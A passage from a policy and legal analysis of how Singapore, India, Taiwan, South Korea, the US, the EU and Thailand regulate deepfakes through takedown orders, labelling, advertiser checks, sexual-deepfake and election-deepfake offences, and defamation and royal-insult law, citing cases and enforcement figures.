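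The order's strength is that it made Meta change its system, so the police did not have to list each fake. Facial recognition suits the problem because there are few ministers, and an advertisement in which a minister appears to recommend a trading scheme is almost certainly fake. Ordinary people are harder to protect this way because the company would need a reference picture of everyone who wanted protection, and many people appear in advertisements legitimately.

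Private victims may get more from the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act, which Singapore's parliament passed in November 2025. It creates an Online Safety Commission that can direct posters or platforms to remove harmful material. This includes "inauthentic material abuse", which covers realistic digital fakes of a person that are likely to cause harm such as distress or humiliation. The Act also lets victims sue, which fills part of the gap that Peng and Lee found in Singapore's law. The government planned to start with five other kinds of harm, including harassment and intimate image abuse, and add the rest in stages. Victims of fakes that are neither sexual nor part of a campaign of harassment would therefore have to wait longer.

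Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud statute requires large advertising platforms to verify who places and pays for an advertisement and to publish that information. Advertisements must also disclose any use of deepfake technology or AI to generate a person's image. In May 2025 the digital ministry fined Meta NT$1 million (about US$33,000) over advertisements that did not properly identify who was behind them.

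Identity checks on advertisers suit impersonation scams better than labels do. The platform only has to verify who the advertiser is, without detecting a cloned voice or judging whether an investment is genuine. A swindler can still rent a verified account or use a stolen identity, but that costs money and leaves records. In the singer's case, knowing who placed the advertisement might help her more than having it removed.

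### Labels that only honest people use

A scammer can generate a clip with an openly released model such as *X-Voice* on a private computer, where no company checks consent or adds a mark. Platforms then have to identify the fake themselves. WITNESS reports that in its own benchmark, detection tools performed inconsistently across file types and contexts, with many false positives and false negatives. A platform might therefore label genuine footage of police violence "synthetic" and miss a careful forgery. Viewers who get used to labels may also trust whatever lacks one.

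WITNESS criticizes India's metadata rules because they do not require platforms to use a common standard, so a service abroad may be unable to read a mark added in India. The rules also do not require cryptographic signing, which would reveal tampering. The identifier shows whose system made a file but not what the AI did to it, so a documentary with AI subtitles could carry the same kind of mark as an invented speech. WITNESS would require AI developers to add readable records when a file is created. This would help platforms with material from cooperative tools, but not with material from a swindler's private model.

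A label does not make up for missing consent, so the better argument for labelling is that a missing label can be easier to prove than fraud. Once a platform has established that an advertisement is synthetic and unlabelled, it can remove it without investigating the app being sold. Indian officials say that labels help users tell real material from synthetic, and IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) describes government detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, which might help with fakes that nobody declares. In response to some of the criticism of its draft, the ministry dropped a requirement for the label to cover 10% of the content and excluded routine editing.

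### Deadlines that reward removal

The stronger objection is that the rules encourage platforms to remove lawful material. In India, a platform that misses a deadline can lose its safe harbour. The amendment expressly protects the safe harbour of a platform that removes material under the rules, and it creates no penalty for removing a lawful post. A moderator who has three hours to decide whether a clip is defamation or satire therefore has a good reason to remove it. WITNESS objects that the same three hours apply to complaints as different as child exploitation and defamation.

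The amendment also requires large platforms to deploy software tools to find material "exactly identical" to items they removed after an official notice. Previously, they only had to "endeavour" to find it. Vengattil and Kalra (2026), in *What is Modi's automated takedown law*, report that Meta's restrictions in India rose more than 130-fold in half a year, which Meta attributes to automated detection of identical copies, not to more legal requests. The rules also call for human oversight and periodic reviews of the tools for accuracy and bias.

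The Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of the main opposition party, disputes that the tools match only identical copies. It sued Meta and the government on 25 November 2026, after Meta blocked birthday greetings, a wedding invitation and tributes that shared only the name or photograph of party leader Rahul Gandhi. The software may be comparing photographs, in which case removing one post would also take down lawful posts that use the same picture.

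That version of events comes from one side of a lawsuit. According to Hindustan Times' *Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts* (2026), Meta argued that the Youth Congress should have complained to Meta's grievance officer first. Sinha (2026), in *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court*, reports that Instagram also restricted political cartoonist Satish Acharya's account and took down legal news site LiveLaw's clips about Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw has brought its own challenge to the copying rule. The Youth Congress case returns to court on 18 January.

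None of these posts is reported to be a deepfake. The three-hour deadline and the copying rule apply to all unlawful material, so a package that the government promotes as protection against deepfakes also speeds up the removal of ordinary political posts. This evidence is a much stronger argument against the deadlines and the automated sweep than against labels, consent prompts or advertiser checks.

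Officials defend the short deadline by arguing that 36 hours was too long once material had gone viral (Singh 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*). This is persuasive for intimate images and scam advertisements, where each hour brings new viewers or losses, but much less so for an alleged insult to a politician, who can usually answer it in public.

A senior official also said that the IT ministry was not issuing the takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). This may be largely right, since state authorities send most of the links that reach platforms through the government's portal. But the ministry wrote the rule that sets the deadline, and when X restricted a satirical post by the film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy, it named the ministry in its notification as the source of the request. The official may have meant only notices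 under the IT Rules, since the ministry can also block material under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act.

The government has also replied that most takedowns over two years targeted financial fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children, a statement cited in Surya and Usmani's *Blocked, never told why*. The paper also cites an analysis by the digital rights group SFLC.in, which found that most of the material removed after a youth protest movement in May 2026 was political. The two findings cover different periods and may both be true. A system used mostly against fraud can still be dangerous to critics when criticism matters most.

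Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026) reports the most useful concession, made at the start of December, when the ministry advised platforms to share official notices with affected users, along with the alleged violation and the action taken. Users cannot sensibly contest a removal without that information. However, this is an advisory, and it leaves out blocking orders under Section 69A. A user whose post is removed in an automated sweep would also need to see the notice against the original post for the explanation to be useful.

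The threat of losing safe harbour can push a platform to keep content up as well as to take it down. In August 2026 a parliamentary committee warned Meta that it could lose the protection unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised for the brief removal of a reel by Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). A company facing such threats has reason to remove a critic's post quickly but hesitate before removing one by the prime minister.

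WITNESS accepts fast removal of child abuse material and intimate images. For other material, it wants platforms to notify the user and allow time for a challenge before removal, and to publish their error rates. That division is sensible, but platforms should also remove fake endorsements quickly, at least when the person impersonated complains. She knows whether she recorded the advertisement, and if she is wrong or lying, the advertiser loses a few days of sales. Mistakenly removing a political clip, however, can keep a lawful post from voters until after they have voted.

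## The case for deepfake crimes: sexual images and elections

A takedown rule doesn't help when a fake has not been posted, and the person it shows cannot sue over a picture they don't know exists. In December 2024 South Korean police seized a man's phone and found 195 sexual fakes that he had stored between May 2019 and December 2020. According to the charges, one combined the face of a woman in his university department with a picture of somebody else's bare chest.

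The case for criminal law starts with victims whom damages do little to help, such as a schoolgirl whose classmates have passed round a fake nude of her. Damages suit people whose voice or face has commercial value, and a teenager who made the fake may have no money to pay them. 백미연 and 박보람 (2025), in a report for a women's policy foundation in Gyeonggi Province, note that South Korea's national support centre helped 1,807 people over sexual fakes in 2024, 92% of whom were under 30.

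Police also have powers that a private claimant lacks. They can search a suspect's home and phone, and in South Korea they can join online groups undercover. The National Assembly extended those undercover operations to cases with adult victims in November 2024, by 272 votes out of 273, according to *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024). As a private claimant, Raj Shamani needed a court order to learn who had impersonated him.

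Police do not always identify a suspect with these powers. Kim reports in *Shades of Deepfake, Digital Sex Crimes and Minor Protection* that police suspended 38.2% of their investigations into sexual fakes in 2023, before the reforms. Kim adds that some minors decide not to report a crime when they learn that the police will notify their parents.

### South Korea's offence

Article 14-2 of South Korea's special act on sexual crimes covers anyone who edits a recording of a person's face, body or voice, against that person's will, into a form that could arouse sexual desire or shame. Prosecutors once had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the result. The 2024 amendments removed that requirement, so making a fake for private use is now a crime.

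The amendments also made it a crime, from 16 October 2024, to watch sexual deepfakes of adults. Jo and Jang's *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* describes a man whom police arrested for putting his former girlfriend's face on another body and spreading the videos on Instagram. At the time, watching such videos was not an offence. Asia Economy's *Government Strengthens Sentences for Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Materials... Punishment Even for Possession* gives the new penalties.

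| Conduct | Before the amendments | After |
|---|---|---|
| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing a sexual fake of an adult | No offence | Up to 3 years in prison, or a fine of up to 30 million won (about US$20,000) |
| Making or distributing one | Up to 5 years | Up to 7 years |
| Doing so for profit | Up to 7 years | At least 3 years |
| Using one to threaten somebody | No specific offence | At least 1 year |

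Punishing viewers is the most contentious part. The argument for it is that viewers create demand and that each new one adds to the victim's humiliation. But a crime of viewing intrudes much further into private life than a crime of sharing, so it matters a great deal what a viewer must have known to be guilty.

A bill that cleared a parliamentary committee on 25 September 2024 punished people who "knowingly" possess or view such material, according to The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment for possessing or viewing deepfake sex* (2024). The country's Supreme Court, 대법원 (2026), sets out the offence without that word, but its judges treat possession as beginning only when the holder knows what the file is. Someone whose phone automatically saves a file from a group chat should therefore be safe until he realises what it shows and keeps it anyway. It is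 less clear how much a viewer must know about the victim's refusal. The refusal is obvious when the victim is a famous singer or a classmate, but a viewer who sees a stranger's face may not even realise that the picture is a fake.

The Supreme Court ruling of 30 April 2026 came from the case of the seized phone. A lower court had acquitted the man of possession because he saved the files years before possession became a crime, and prosecutors had not shown that he did anything new with them afterwards. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that possession continues for as long as a person keeps control of the file. He could therefore be guilty for the two months between the law's start and the seizure, though not for the years before. Under this ruling, anyone who still has files saved before the law began must delete them.

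A South Korean criminal case resembles Öhman's thought experiment about a hidden pornographic deepfake, except that the police discovered the file. Chinese law also forbids making such a file, but a Chinese victim would have to find out about it and sue.

The offence protects celebrities on the same terms. In June 2026 the entertainment company SM announced that the Daegu High Court had sentenced a man to two and a half years for making and selling sexual deepfakes of two members of the girl group aespa (Kim 2026, *Person Who Distributed Deepfake Videos of Girl Group aespa Sentenced*). The sentence is below the new three-year minimum for commercial offences, which suggests that the judges found mitigating circumstances or applied the older penalties.

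백미연 and 박보람 identify two gaps in the offence. A person can post a woman's ordinary photograph and personal details next to a sex video of someone else, so that viewers think she is in it. Nobody has edited her picture, so Article 14-2 does not apply, although the harm may be just as great. The article also assumes an original recording of the victim. AI can already generate a recognisable person from a text prompt alone, and the user could argue that there was nothing to edit. A likeness right avoids that problem because it depends on whether people recognise the person shown.

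### Sexual fakes in Taiwan, Japan, the United States and the EU

Taiwan added an offence to its Criminal Code in 2023. Article 319-4 covers computer-made sexual images that falsely depict a real person, where the maker intends to show them to others and they could cause harm. Making or spreading them carries up to five years in prison, or seven if the motive is profit. The offence is narrower than South Korea's because prosecutors must prove an intention to distribute. It does not cover people who keep such images to themselves or only view them.

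Japan has relied on general criminal law, mainly the offences of distributing obscene material and defamation, and neither fits well. Obscenity law protects public morals, so it depends on how explicit the picture is, not on whether the woman consented. Japanese pornographers blur genitals to comply, and a deepfake maker can do the same. Defamation law protects her reputation, but it requires a complaint from her and a public statement of fact, which the maker can dispute by labelling the video as fake. As with the civil claims that Japan's Ministry of Justice panel examined, a victim can probably find a law that covers publication, but no law specifically covers making or keeping a fake of an adult.

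The American Take It Down Act also focuses on publication. In October 2023 somebody used Instagram photographs of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old Texan, to make sexual deepfakes. Snapchat took nine months to remove them, and her case helped persuade Congress to act. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. Publishing such a fake now carries up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish one carries up to 18 months, or 30 months if the victim is a minor.

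The Act applies to a "digital forgery", which a reasonable person could not tell apart from an authentic picture. South Korea's offence has no such realism test in its wording, so a crude composite can qualify. When the person depicted is an adult, American prosecutors must also show that the material is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it. The Act exempts disclosures made to report a crime, conduct legal proceedings, provide medical care, teach, or help a victim. It does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult without sharing it, though some states go further, including Texas, which made producing one a crime in 2023.

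The Act's rules for platforms became fully binding in May 2026. The Federal Trade Commission enforces them and can seek more than $53,000 for each violation, but victims cannot sue the platform under the Act. The rules do not cover email or broadband providers.

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude, and AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material. The ban could prevent many fakes that criminal courts would only deal with afterwards, because most teenagers who make them use a ready-made app. But the Act regulates companies that supply AI and people who use it professionally, so a boy who uses such an app on a classmate's picture is subject to national criminal law, such as the offence Italy created in 2025. Like labelling rules, the ban can do little about openly released models.

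### South Korea's election ban

Election deepfakes may harm the candidate, but the main argument for banning them is that they could lead voters to choose based on something that never happened, and a court can't restore those votes.

South Korean politicians first used deepfakes in their own campaigns. During the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's party released videos in which an AI avatar of him gave cheeky answers to questions. Before the local elections that June, when Yoon was president, some of the party's candidates used an avatar of him to fake his endorsement. The National Election Commission had no penalty it could apply.

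When legislators took up the problem in late 2023, most at first favoured allowing labelled AI material, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). Jang Dong-hyeok, a committee member from Yoon's party, argued that fakes were hard to define and easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a complete ban. It took the 90-day period from an existing rule on when legislators may publish reports about their own work.

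Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act now restricts campaigning with AI-generated sound, images or video that are hard to distinguish from reality. In the 90 days before an election and on polling day, anyone who makes, edits, distributes, screens or posts such material for campaigning faces up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 to 50 million won (roughly US$7,000 to US$34,000). Before that period, campaigners may use it with a label, and leaving off the label can bring an administrative fine of up to 10 million won.

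The election commission decides in the first instance what counts as a banned deepfake. Its *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), a casebook for the local elections of 3 June 2026, sets a low threshold. A clip can count even if someone who studied it closely, or knew about deepfakes, could tell it was false. Labelling a clip does not exempt it once the 90 days have begun, and campaigners must take down earlier fakes before then. Even a cartoon character with a candidate's real voice can break the rule if viewers might think the scene really happened.

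The casebook excludes text and pictures altered by hand in an ordinary editing program. Legislators may use realistic AI material to report on their own work, and parties may use it for their normal activities and some internal primaries. Non-partisan videos urging people to vote are also allowed. None of these exceptions covers satire as such.

The ban applies to praise as well as attacks. In April 2025 the commission warned that it was illegal to post a clone of a candidate's voice with a message of support, according to 한국법률일보's *6·3 제21대 대통령선거에서 지지하는 예비후보자의 딥보이스 음성 또는 딥페이크 이미지를 제작해*. The person in the clip need not be a candidate, or even exist. If a supporter cloned our invented singer's voice to endorse a mayor, the clip would break the ban.

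### How the commission has used it

The commission mostly asks platforms to delete posts. Authorities detected 388 illegal election fakes in the 2024 general election and 10,510 in the 2025 presidential race (Ahn, 2026, *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election*). By 20 May 2026, two weeks before the local elections, the commission had requested 8,832 deletions but had issued only 32 warnings, made two criminal complaints and requested one investigation.

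South Korea's election commission filed its first complaint over deepfake electioneering on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election, against three people who ran YouTube channels. Asia Economy's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering* reports that they allegedly posted pictures of candidates in prison uniforms 35 times, and ten videos in which AI-generated newsreaders promoted or attacked candidates. The first financial penalties followed in December 2025, when a local branch of the commission fined two people 5 million won each, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). The 90-day period before the next election had not yet begun, so those fines concerned the labelling rule.

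Park Seong-jin seems to have been the first candidate whom the commission reported over a deepfake, as OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) indicates. Korea JoongAng Daily describes the complaint against him, made on 9 February 2026, as the first against anyone, which overlooks the YouTube case. Park, who wanted to be mayor of a district in Ulsan, posted a news-style video with an AI newsreader, claiming that *TIME* magazine had picked him as the person to lead the district. He withdrew from the race two weeks after the complaint. The 90-day ban did not begin until 5 March, so the commission accused him of spreading false information, an offence that carries heavier penalties when a campaign deepfake lacks the required label.

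Other material was much less harmful. In May 2026 an AI picture showed a man who looked like Cho Kuk, the leader of a small opposition party who was running for parliament. The man was seen from behind, carrying shopping bags through a market and wearing the party's jacket. Cho's campaign said it had not made the image, which seems unlikely to mislead anyone about how to vote. Officials say supporters often ask why the commission is interfering with posts they made as fans.

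Officials also need help deciding what is AI-made. The commission has 440 people working on false information and defamation, and uses a detection program called Aegis. Ahn reports that a detection model built by the interior ministry and the National Forensic Service was about 92% accurate in tests. Such a model is useful for choosing which posts to examine, but a prosecutor would need better evidence, such as the original file or the maker's account history.

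### Singapore's ban on fakes of candidates

Singapore's law is narrower. The government tabled it in September 2024 and parliament passed it the following month. It covers online election advertising that uses digital means to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, if the clip is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. The legal scholar Lasse Schuldt analyses the bill in *Every Fake You Make* (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

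| | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | 90 days before polling, and polling day | From the writ that starts an election until polls close (18 days in 2025) |
| What it covers | Realistic AI material used to campaign, whoever it shows | Realistic digital fakes of candidates in online election advertising |
| Who decides first | National Election Commission | Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election |
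| Main exceptions | Text, manual editing, legislators' reports, normal party activities | Private and domestic messages, authorised news outlets |
| Maximum for an individual | 7 years in prison or a 50 million won fine | 12 months in prison, a S$1,000 fine (about US$780), or both |

The prosecution must prove that the accused knew, or should have known, that the material was election advertising. The accused then has to prove that they did not know the clip was false and had no reason to think so, which is hard for somebody who forwards a convincing video to a public page. The Returning Officer can have material removed without waiting for a trial. Abbas and colleagues note that the law also punishes false or misleading declarations, which should discourage candidates from claiming that an embarrassing but genuine recording is fake.

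Singapore's general election of May 2025 does not seem to have produced any reported prosecution under the ban. Abbas and colleagues mention a video of the late prime minister Lee Kuan Yew that circulated before the election. Because he died in 2015 and was not a candidate, the ban does not cover such a video, even if voters cared more about his supposed views than about any candidate's. South Korea's ban would cover a realistic AI video of a dead president if somebody used it to campaign.

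Taiwan's general election offence punishes people who spread falsehoods to help or harm a candidate, whatever technology they use, if the falsehood could injure the public or another person. 最高檢察署's *AI生成或深度偽造（Deepfake）影音、圖片、文字妨害選舉公正性案例研究* (2023), a study by Taiwan's top prosecution office, applies the offence to AI-made sound, pictures and text, and gives the basic maximum sentence as five years.

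### What separates these crimes from a likeness right

In a likeness case, the person copied decides whether to sue and what to ask for. In a criminal case, prosecutors make those decisions and the state pays. The state also investigates for the victim, who loses control of the case and may get no money. The Take It Down Act lets a court order a convicted person to compensate the victim, but a conviction does not by itself remove the copies.

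Deepfake crimes also target specific harms instead of giving people general control over their identity. A classmate and a member of aespa have the same protection from sexual fakes, and neither has to prove that her face attracts customers. But the bookseller that used a clone of the educator Li's voice would be guilty of neither a sexual nor an election offence.

The sexual offences depend on whether somebody agreed to the sexual use of their image, but consent matters much less in elections. South Korean candidates cannot authorise realistic avatars of themselves during the 90 days before an election, and the exceptions in Singapore's bill do not mention a candidate's consent. A likeness right would let candidates license their own avatars, which could still mislead voters about whether the candidate had really given a speech.

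### The objection that election bans catch satire

In October 2025, Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the 90-day ban. Open Net (2025) objects that the ban applies regardless of whether the content is true, the person shown agreed, or a label says it is AI-made. It would cover a reconstruction of a real event that no camera recorded, and a parody that questions a candidate's fitness for office. Fake videos mocking the conservative politicians Hong Jun-pyo and Han Dong-hoon did spread before the 2025 election, according to Asia Economy's *Eradicating Deepfake in Presidential Election... National Election Commission Deploys Large-scale Surveillance Personnel*.

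Defenders of the ban can reply that timing justifies it. A false clip that appears two days before polling may reach more people than any correction, and prosecutors cannot easily prove its effect on the vote. Schuldt, who opposes blanket bans, acknowledges that they are practical for this reason. He notes that nobody had yet been convicted of a crime under Singapore's 2019 law on online falsehoods, and suggests this may be partly because likely harm is hard to prove. Labels are a weak alternative because anyone can crop them out and repost the clip. Satirists can still draw cartoons, write sketches or hire impersonators.

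The ban is also limited to campaigning, and South Korean law does not count merely expressing an opinion about an election as campaigning, which in theory helps comedians. However, the commission's casebook quotes a Supreme Court ruling that judges can more readily infer an aim to affect the result as polling day approaches, even without an explicit appeal to voters. A joke about a candidate is therefore most likely to count as campaigning during the period when the ban applies.

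The reply works better for Singapore than for South Korea. Schuldt writes that both countries have made every election deepfake a crime, but Singapore's test requires that somebody would reasonably believe the clip. An obvious joke should therefore be legal, though the phrase "some members of the general public" leaves room for a cautious official to disagree. South Korea's commission is much stricter and has told website operators that a deepfake breaks the law if there is any possibility of misunderstanding, according to Asia Economy's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*.

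South Korea's ban doesn't cover manual editing, which also weakens the argument that it is about deception. Someone who makes a clearly labelled AI parody can go to prison, but the ban doesn't apply to a skilled forger who uses no AI. Legislators could allow labelled parody and still punish people who crop out the label or spread a lie about a candidate, as the commission's complaint against Park shows. The pictures of candidates in prison uniforms would remain a hard case, because some viewers would see a joke about a politician's legal troubles and others might think he had been jailed.

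## The case for punishing insult: defamation and royal-insult law

A fake picture of a politician in prison uniform can ruin the politician's reputation at any time, but bans on election deepfakes apply for only a few weeks or months. Defamation and insult laws apply all year and to any technology. They also long predate deepfakes, so police could use them without waiting for new legislation.

Defenders of these laws argue that a whole society relies on honour. People choose doctors, lenders and leaders largely by reputation, so anyone who fabricates a disgrace also misleads everybody who would have trusted the victim. They conclude that the state has its own reason to prosecute, as it does with forged banknotes, and should not leave victims to bring their own lawsuits.

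Defenders of royal-insult laws argue that a monarch needs the state's help even more, because a king who sued a critic would have to dispute his own conduct with a subject in open court. Thailand's constitution gives the king a position of "revered worship" and lets nobody accuse or sue him, so he is clearly not expected to defend his name like a private person. At a United Nations review in 2021, a Thai foreign ministry representative called the monarchy "one of the main pillars of the nation", according to Euronews (2021). Prachatai's *Universal Periodic Review (UPR)* records that the ministry's permanent secretary, Thani Thongphakdi, told the same review that the royal-insult law reflects Thai society and protects national security.

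Voice cloning adds a practical argument for royal-insult law. Thailand's army overthrew the government in 2006 and again in 2014, and many Thais would treat a king's words at such a moment as decisive. A cloned royal voice that seemed to dismiss a government or endorse a coup could bring crowds or soldiers onto the streets before the palace could deny it.

This is a strong reason to punish whoever makes such a clip, but the clip is dangerous because it deceives people, and a royal-insult law punishes disrespect instead. A fake speech in which the king praises the army and calls for calm insults nobody, yet it could do far more damage than a rude cartoon.

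### Fakes that escape defamation law

Ordinary defamation law has a similar gap, because a fake has to lower the victim's standing with people who take it as fact. If somebody makes a convincing, unlabelled deepfake of a mayor taking a bribe, the mayor has a very good case, because viewers will believe something false and disgraceful about her.

If the clip instead shows her rescuing a child from a flood, she probably has no claim because viewers think better of her, although voters may later conclude that she staged it. If the bribe clip carries a large "AI-generated" label, nobody has told viewers that she took money. A judge might still side with her if the label was easy to miss, or if a caption hinted that the scene was close to the truth. If the clip shows her sobbing over a lost football match, people may laugh at her without thinking less of her character.

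Thailand has an offence that covers the sobbing clip. In June 2026 the country's Anti-Fake News Centre warned against using AI to give other people exaggerated emotions in pictures. The Nation Thailand's *Anti-Fake News Centre warns AI deepfake images breach Thai law* lists the offences that might apply, shown here with the royal-insult law.

| Thai offence | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
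| Defamation by publication | Published material that damages someone's reputation or exposes them to contempt or hatred | Up to 2 years in prison and a fine of 200,000 baht (about US$6,000) |
| Altered images, under the Computer Crime Act | A published picture of someone, edited electronically, that embarrasses them | Up to 3 years and a fine of 200,000 baht |
| False data, under the Computer Crime Act | Distorted or false data put into a computer system | Up to 5 years or a fine of 100,000 baht |
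| Section 112 | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | 3 to 15 years for each count |

The altered-image offence has a low threshold because embarrassment is enough. Viewers need not believe the picture, so labelling it as altered may not protect its maker. The offence also has a higher maximum sentence than defamation, which is hard to justify. Editing a photo to give a colleague a silly expression could in theory bring three years in prison, while inventing a bribery story in words brings at most two. The Centre mentions fabricated voices only under defamation, so an embarrassing voice clone may not fall under the image offence.

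The false-data offence is the better answer to a fake royal speech. It applies to false data likely to damage the public, as a forged royal order during a crisis plainly could, whether the clip flatters or insults the king. Prosecutors could therefore deal with the most dangerous kind of royal deepfake without using the royal-insult law.

### Criminal defamation in Thailand and South Korea

A recent Thai case is close to what defenders of criminal defamation have in mind, although no AI is known to have been involved. In late October 2026 a post spread online showing a bank slip for an apparent payment of 7 million baht (about US$210,000) to Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul, supposedly a bribe. The bank and the authorities said the slip was a forgery. *7 million baht 112* (2026), a post on Political Prisoners in Thailand, a blog that campaigns against the royal-insult law, reports that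 police accuse a 26-year-old man called Chairat of posting it and have held him since 30 October. It also reports that Anutin has filed complaints for defamation and computer crime. If the accusation is true, somebody forged evidence of corruption against a head of government, which few legal systems would ignore.

On 13 November, however, police visited Chairat in prison and charged him under Section 112 over a separate Facebook comment about the king. The blog concludes that the government is using the royal-insult law to protect itself. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, since police searching a suspect's account may find other posts.

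Under Thai defamation law, a defendant who proves that a statement is true normally escapes punishment, unless it concerns a private matter and the proof would not benefit the public. But powerful complainants can still punish defendants by putting them through a case. In January 2026 people who had commented on Facebook about the politician Thamanat Prompow had to answer defamation charges at a police station in Phayao, in the far north. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights' *The Supreme Court sentenced “Busbas” to 46 years under Section 112* (2026) reports that the station refused to transfer the cases to the defendants' home provinces, so they had to make the long trip.

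Foreign officials can use the law too. Murray Hunter, an Australian writer who lives in Thailand, faced criminal defamation charges there over four online articles about Malaysia's communications regulator. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights says the complainant withdrew the case in February 2026 after a settlement.

South Korean defamation law has traditionally punished even true statements, unless the speaker acted solely in the public interest. It has punished false statements more heavily. The Constitutional Court upheld the rule on true statements in 2021 by five votes to four.

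A deepfake's maker can rarely plead truth, so the rule on truth matters less here than South Korea's separate offence of insult, which requires an expression of contempt but no factual claim. That offence could cover a mocking fake that nobody believes. In February 2023 the Supreme Court considered the case of a YouTuber who had covered another person's face with a dog's in his videos. The court accepted that a composite image could be as insulting as words, but did not think this one went far enough. The ruling left some room for rude editing, which the wording of Thailand's altered-image offence does not obviously do.

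### Section 112 and the people it protects

*The unsayable* (2026), by the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH) and Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, explains that Section 112 makes it an offence to defame, insult or threaten the king, the queen, the heir or the regent. A military junta set the sentence at three to fifteen years in 1976; the maximum had been seven years, with no minimum. A petition against the increase attracted more than 59,000 signatures, but the Speaker of the House rejected it in October 2026 because it concerned state policy rather than people's rights, according to Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Don't mess with 112* (2026).

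Judges sentence each count separately, so a person who posts often can receive a very long sentence. Mongkhon Thirakot got 50 years for 25 Facebook posts, which included clips from an American comedy show and a BBC documentary. The Supreme Court reduced this to 46 years in December 2025. Most sentences are far shorter, most commonly a year and a half, because judges usually halve the term for a guilty plea. They also often suspend the sentence.

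Thai courts have also extended the royal-insult law to former kings. In February 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a sentence of three years and four months for comments about the 1946 death of King Rama VIII. In an earlier case, a Bangkok court had reasoned that an insult to a past king could affect the present one. A Thai king's protection appears to have no time limit, whereas Germany's law and Denmark's bill set fixed terms.

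Some judges go further and protect the monarchy as an institution. Pimchanok Jirataiyanon wrote in 2022 that "the institution" was "shit", and argued at trial that she meant an educational institution. Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Judicial injustice and 112* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court upheld her two-year sentence on 19 November 2026, holding that the law protects more than the king's reputation.

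Nine days earlier a court in Khon Kaen had read the law more narrowly, acquitting an activist who gave a three-finger protest salute at a ceremony attended by Princess Sirindhorn, the king's sister. The judges held that Section 112 does not cover her, and that the gesture was insulting but not defamatory (Political Prisoners in Thailand's *No 112 cover for Sirindhorn* (2026)). The second holding is hard to reconcile with the law's wording, which punishes insults as well as defamation. The Supreme Court had already upheld a two-year sentence for a man who threw a bag of red liquid at a royal portrait, although it did not consider the act defamatory.

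A satirist therefore cannot reliably predict whether a fake video of a princess, or of a king from the last century, is a crime.

### Complaints, convictions and bail

Anyone may report an insult to the king. By the end of January 2026, at least 169 of the 319 cases since 2020 had begun with a complaint from a member of the public. In August, police summoned a woman called Kesanee over video clips after a complaint from a man she was already in a personal dispute with.

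The leader of one royalist group files complaints in Phatthalung, in the south, and a defendant from Chanthaburi had to answer one of them about 1,087 kilometres from home. The public's right to complain lets a private enemy start a case that carries up to 15 years in prison, though defenders of the law could say it also shows how widely people revere the king.

Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, whose members defend many of the accused, counted at least 293 people charged under Section 112 between the start of the 2020 protests and the end of August 2026. The total since the military coup of May 2014 was at least 461 people by July 2026, of whom 199 had received prison sentences, some of them suspended. At least 21 were children, the youngest aged 14. Online posts account for 55% of the cases since 2020, so an AI case is most likely to begin online.

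Courts convicted 169 (84%) of the 201 people whose cases produced verdicts between November 2020 and July 2026. A high conviction rate can mean that prosecutors choose their cases carefully, and many defendants plead guilty to shorten their sentences. The bail refusals are harder to explain. In the first seven months of 2026, judges refused 82 of 91 bail applications, counting appeals against earlier refusals. According to FIDH, they refused bail to the human rights lawyer Arnon Nampa 146 times between September 2023 and March 2026, each time calling him a flight risk without giving reasons specific to his case.

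An amnesty for political offences took effect in August 2026, but legislators excluded Section 112.

### Intent, truth and a vaccine company

Prosecutors must show that the accused meant to defame, insult or threaten somebody whom the law protects. How much this requirement protects the accused depends heavily on the judge. Rulings varied, for example, in a series of cases about Siam Bioscience, a company that King Rama IX founded and King Rama X indirectly owns. It won the right to produce a COVID-19 vaccine in Thailand.

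In a Facebook livestream in January 2021, the politician Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit questioned how the government had arranged the vaccine deal and asked it to publish the agreement. Prosecutors argued that his remarks were misleading and implicated the monarchy. The Criminal Court acquitted him in May 2026, finding that he had criticised the government's management of the vaccine and had not intended to insult the king. It also held that his references to Siam Bioscience were not defamatory because they were based on facts, according to JURIST's *Thailand criminal court acquits political leader of lèse majesté charges*.

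The same month, an appeal court reversed the acquittal of Piyarat Chongthep, an opposition member of parliament, over banners that criticised the same vaccine deal. It sentenced him to three years because the message could damage the king's honour and expose the king to contempt. Other courts had already imprisoned activists for speeches on the subject. The wording of the banners may have been worse than Thanathorn's, but Piyarat's judges also seem to have looked at what his words might do to the king's standing, while Thanathorn's judges looked at what he was trying to criticise.

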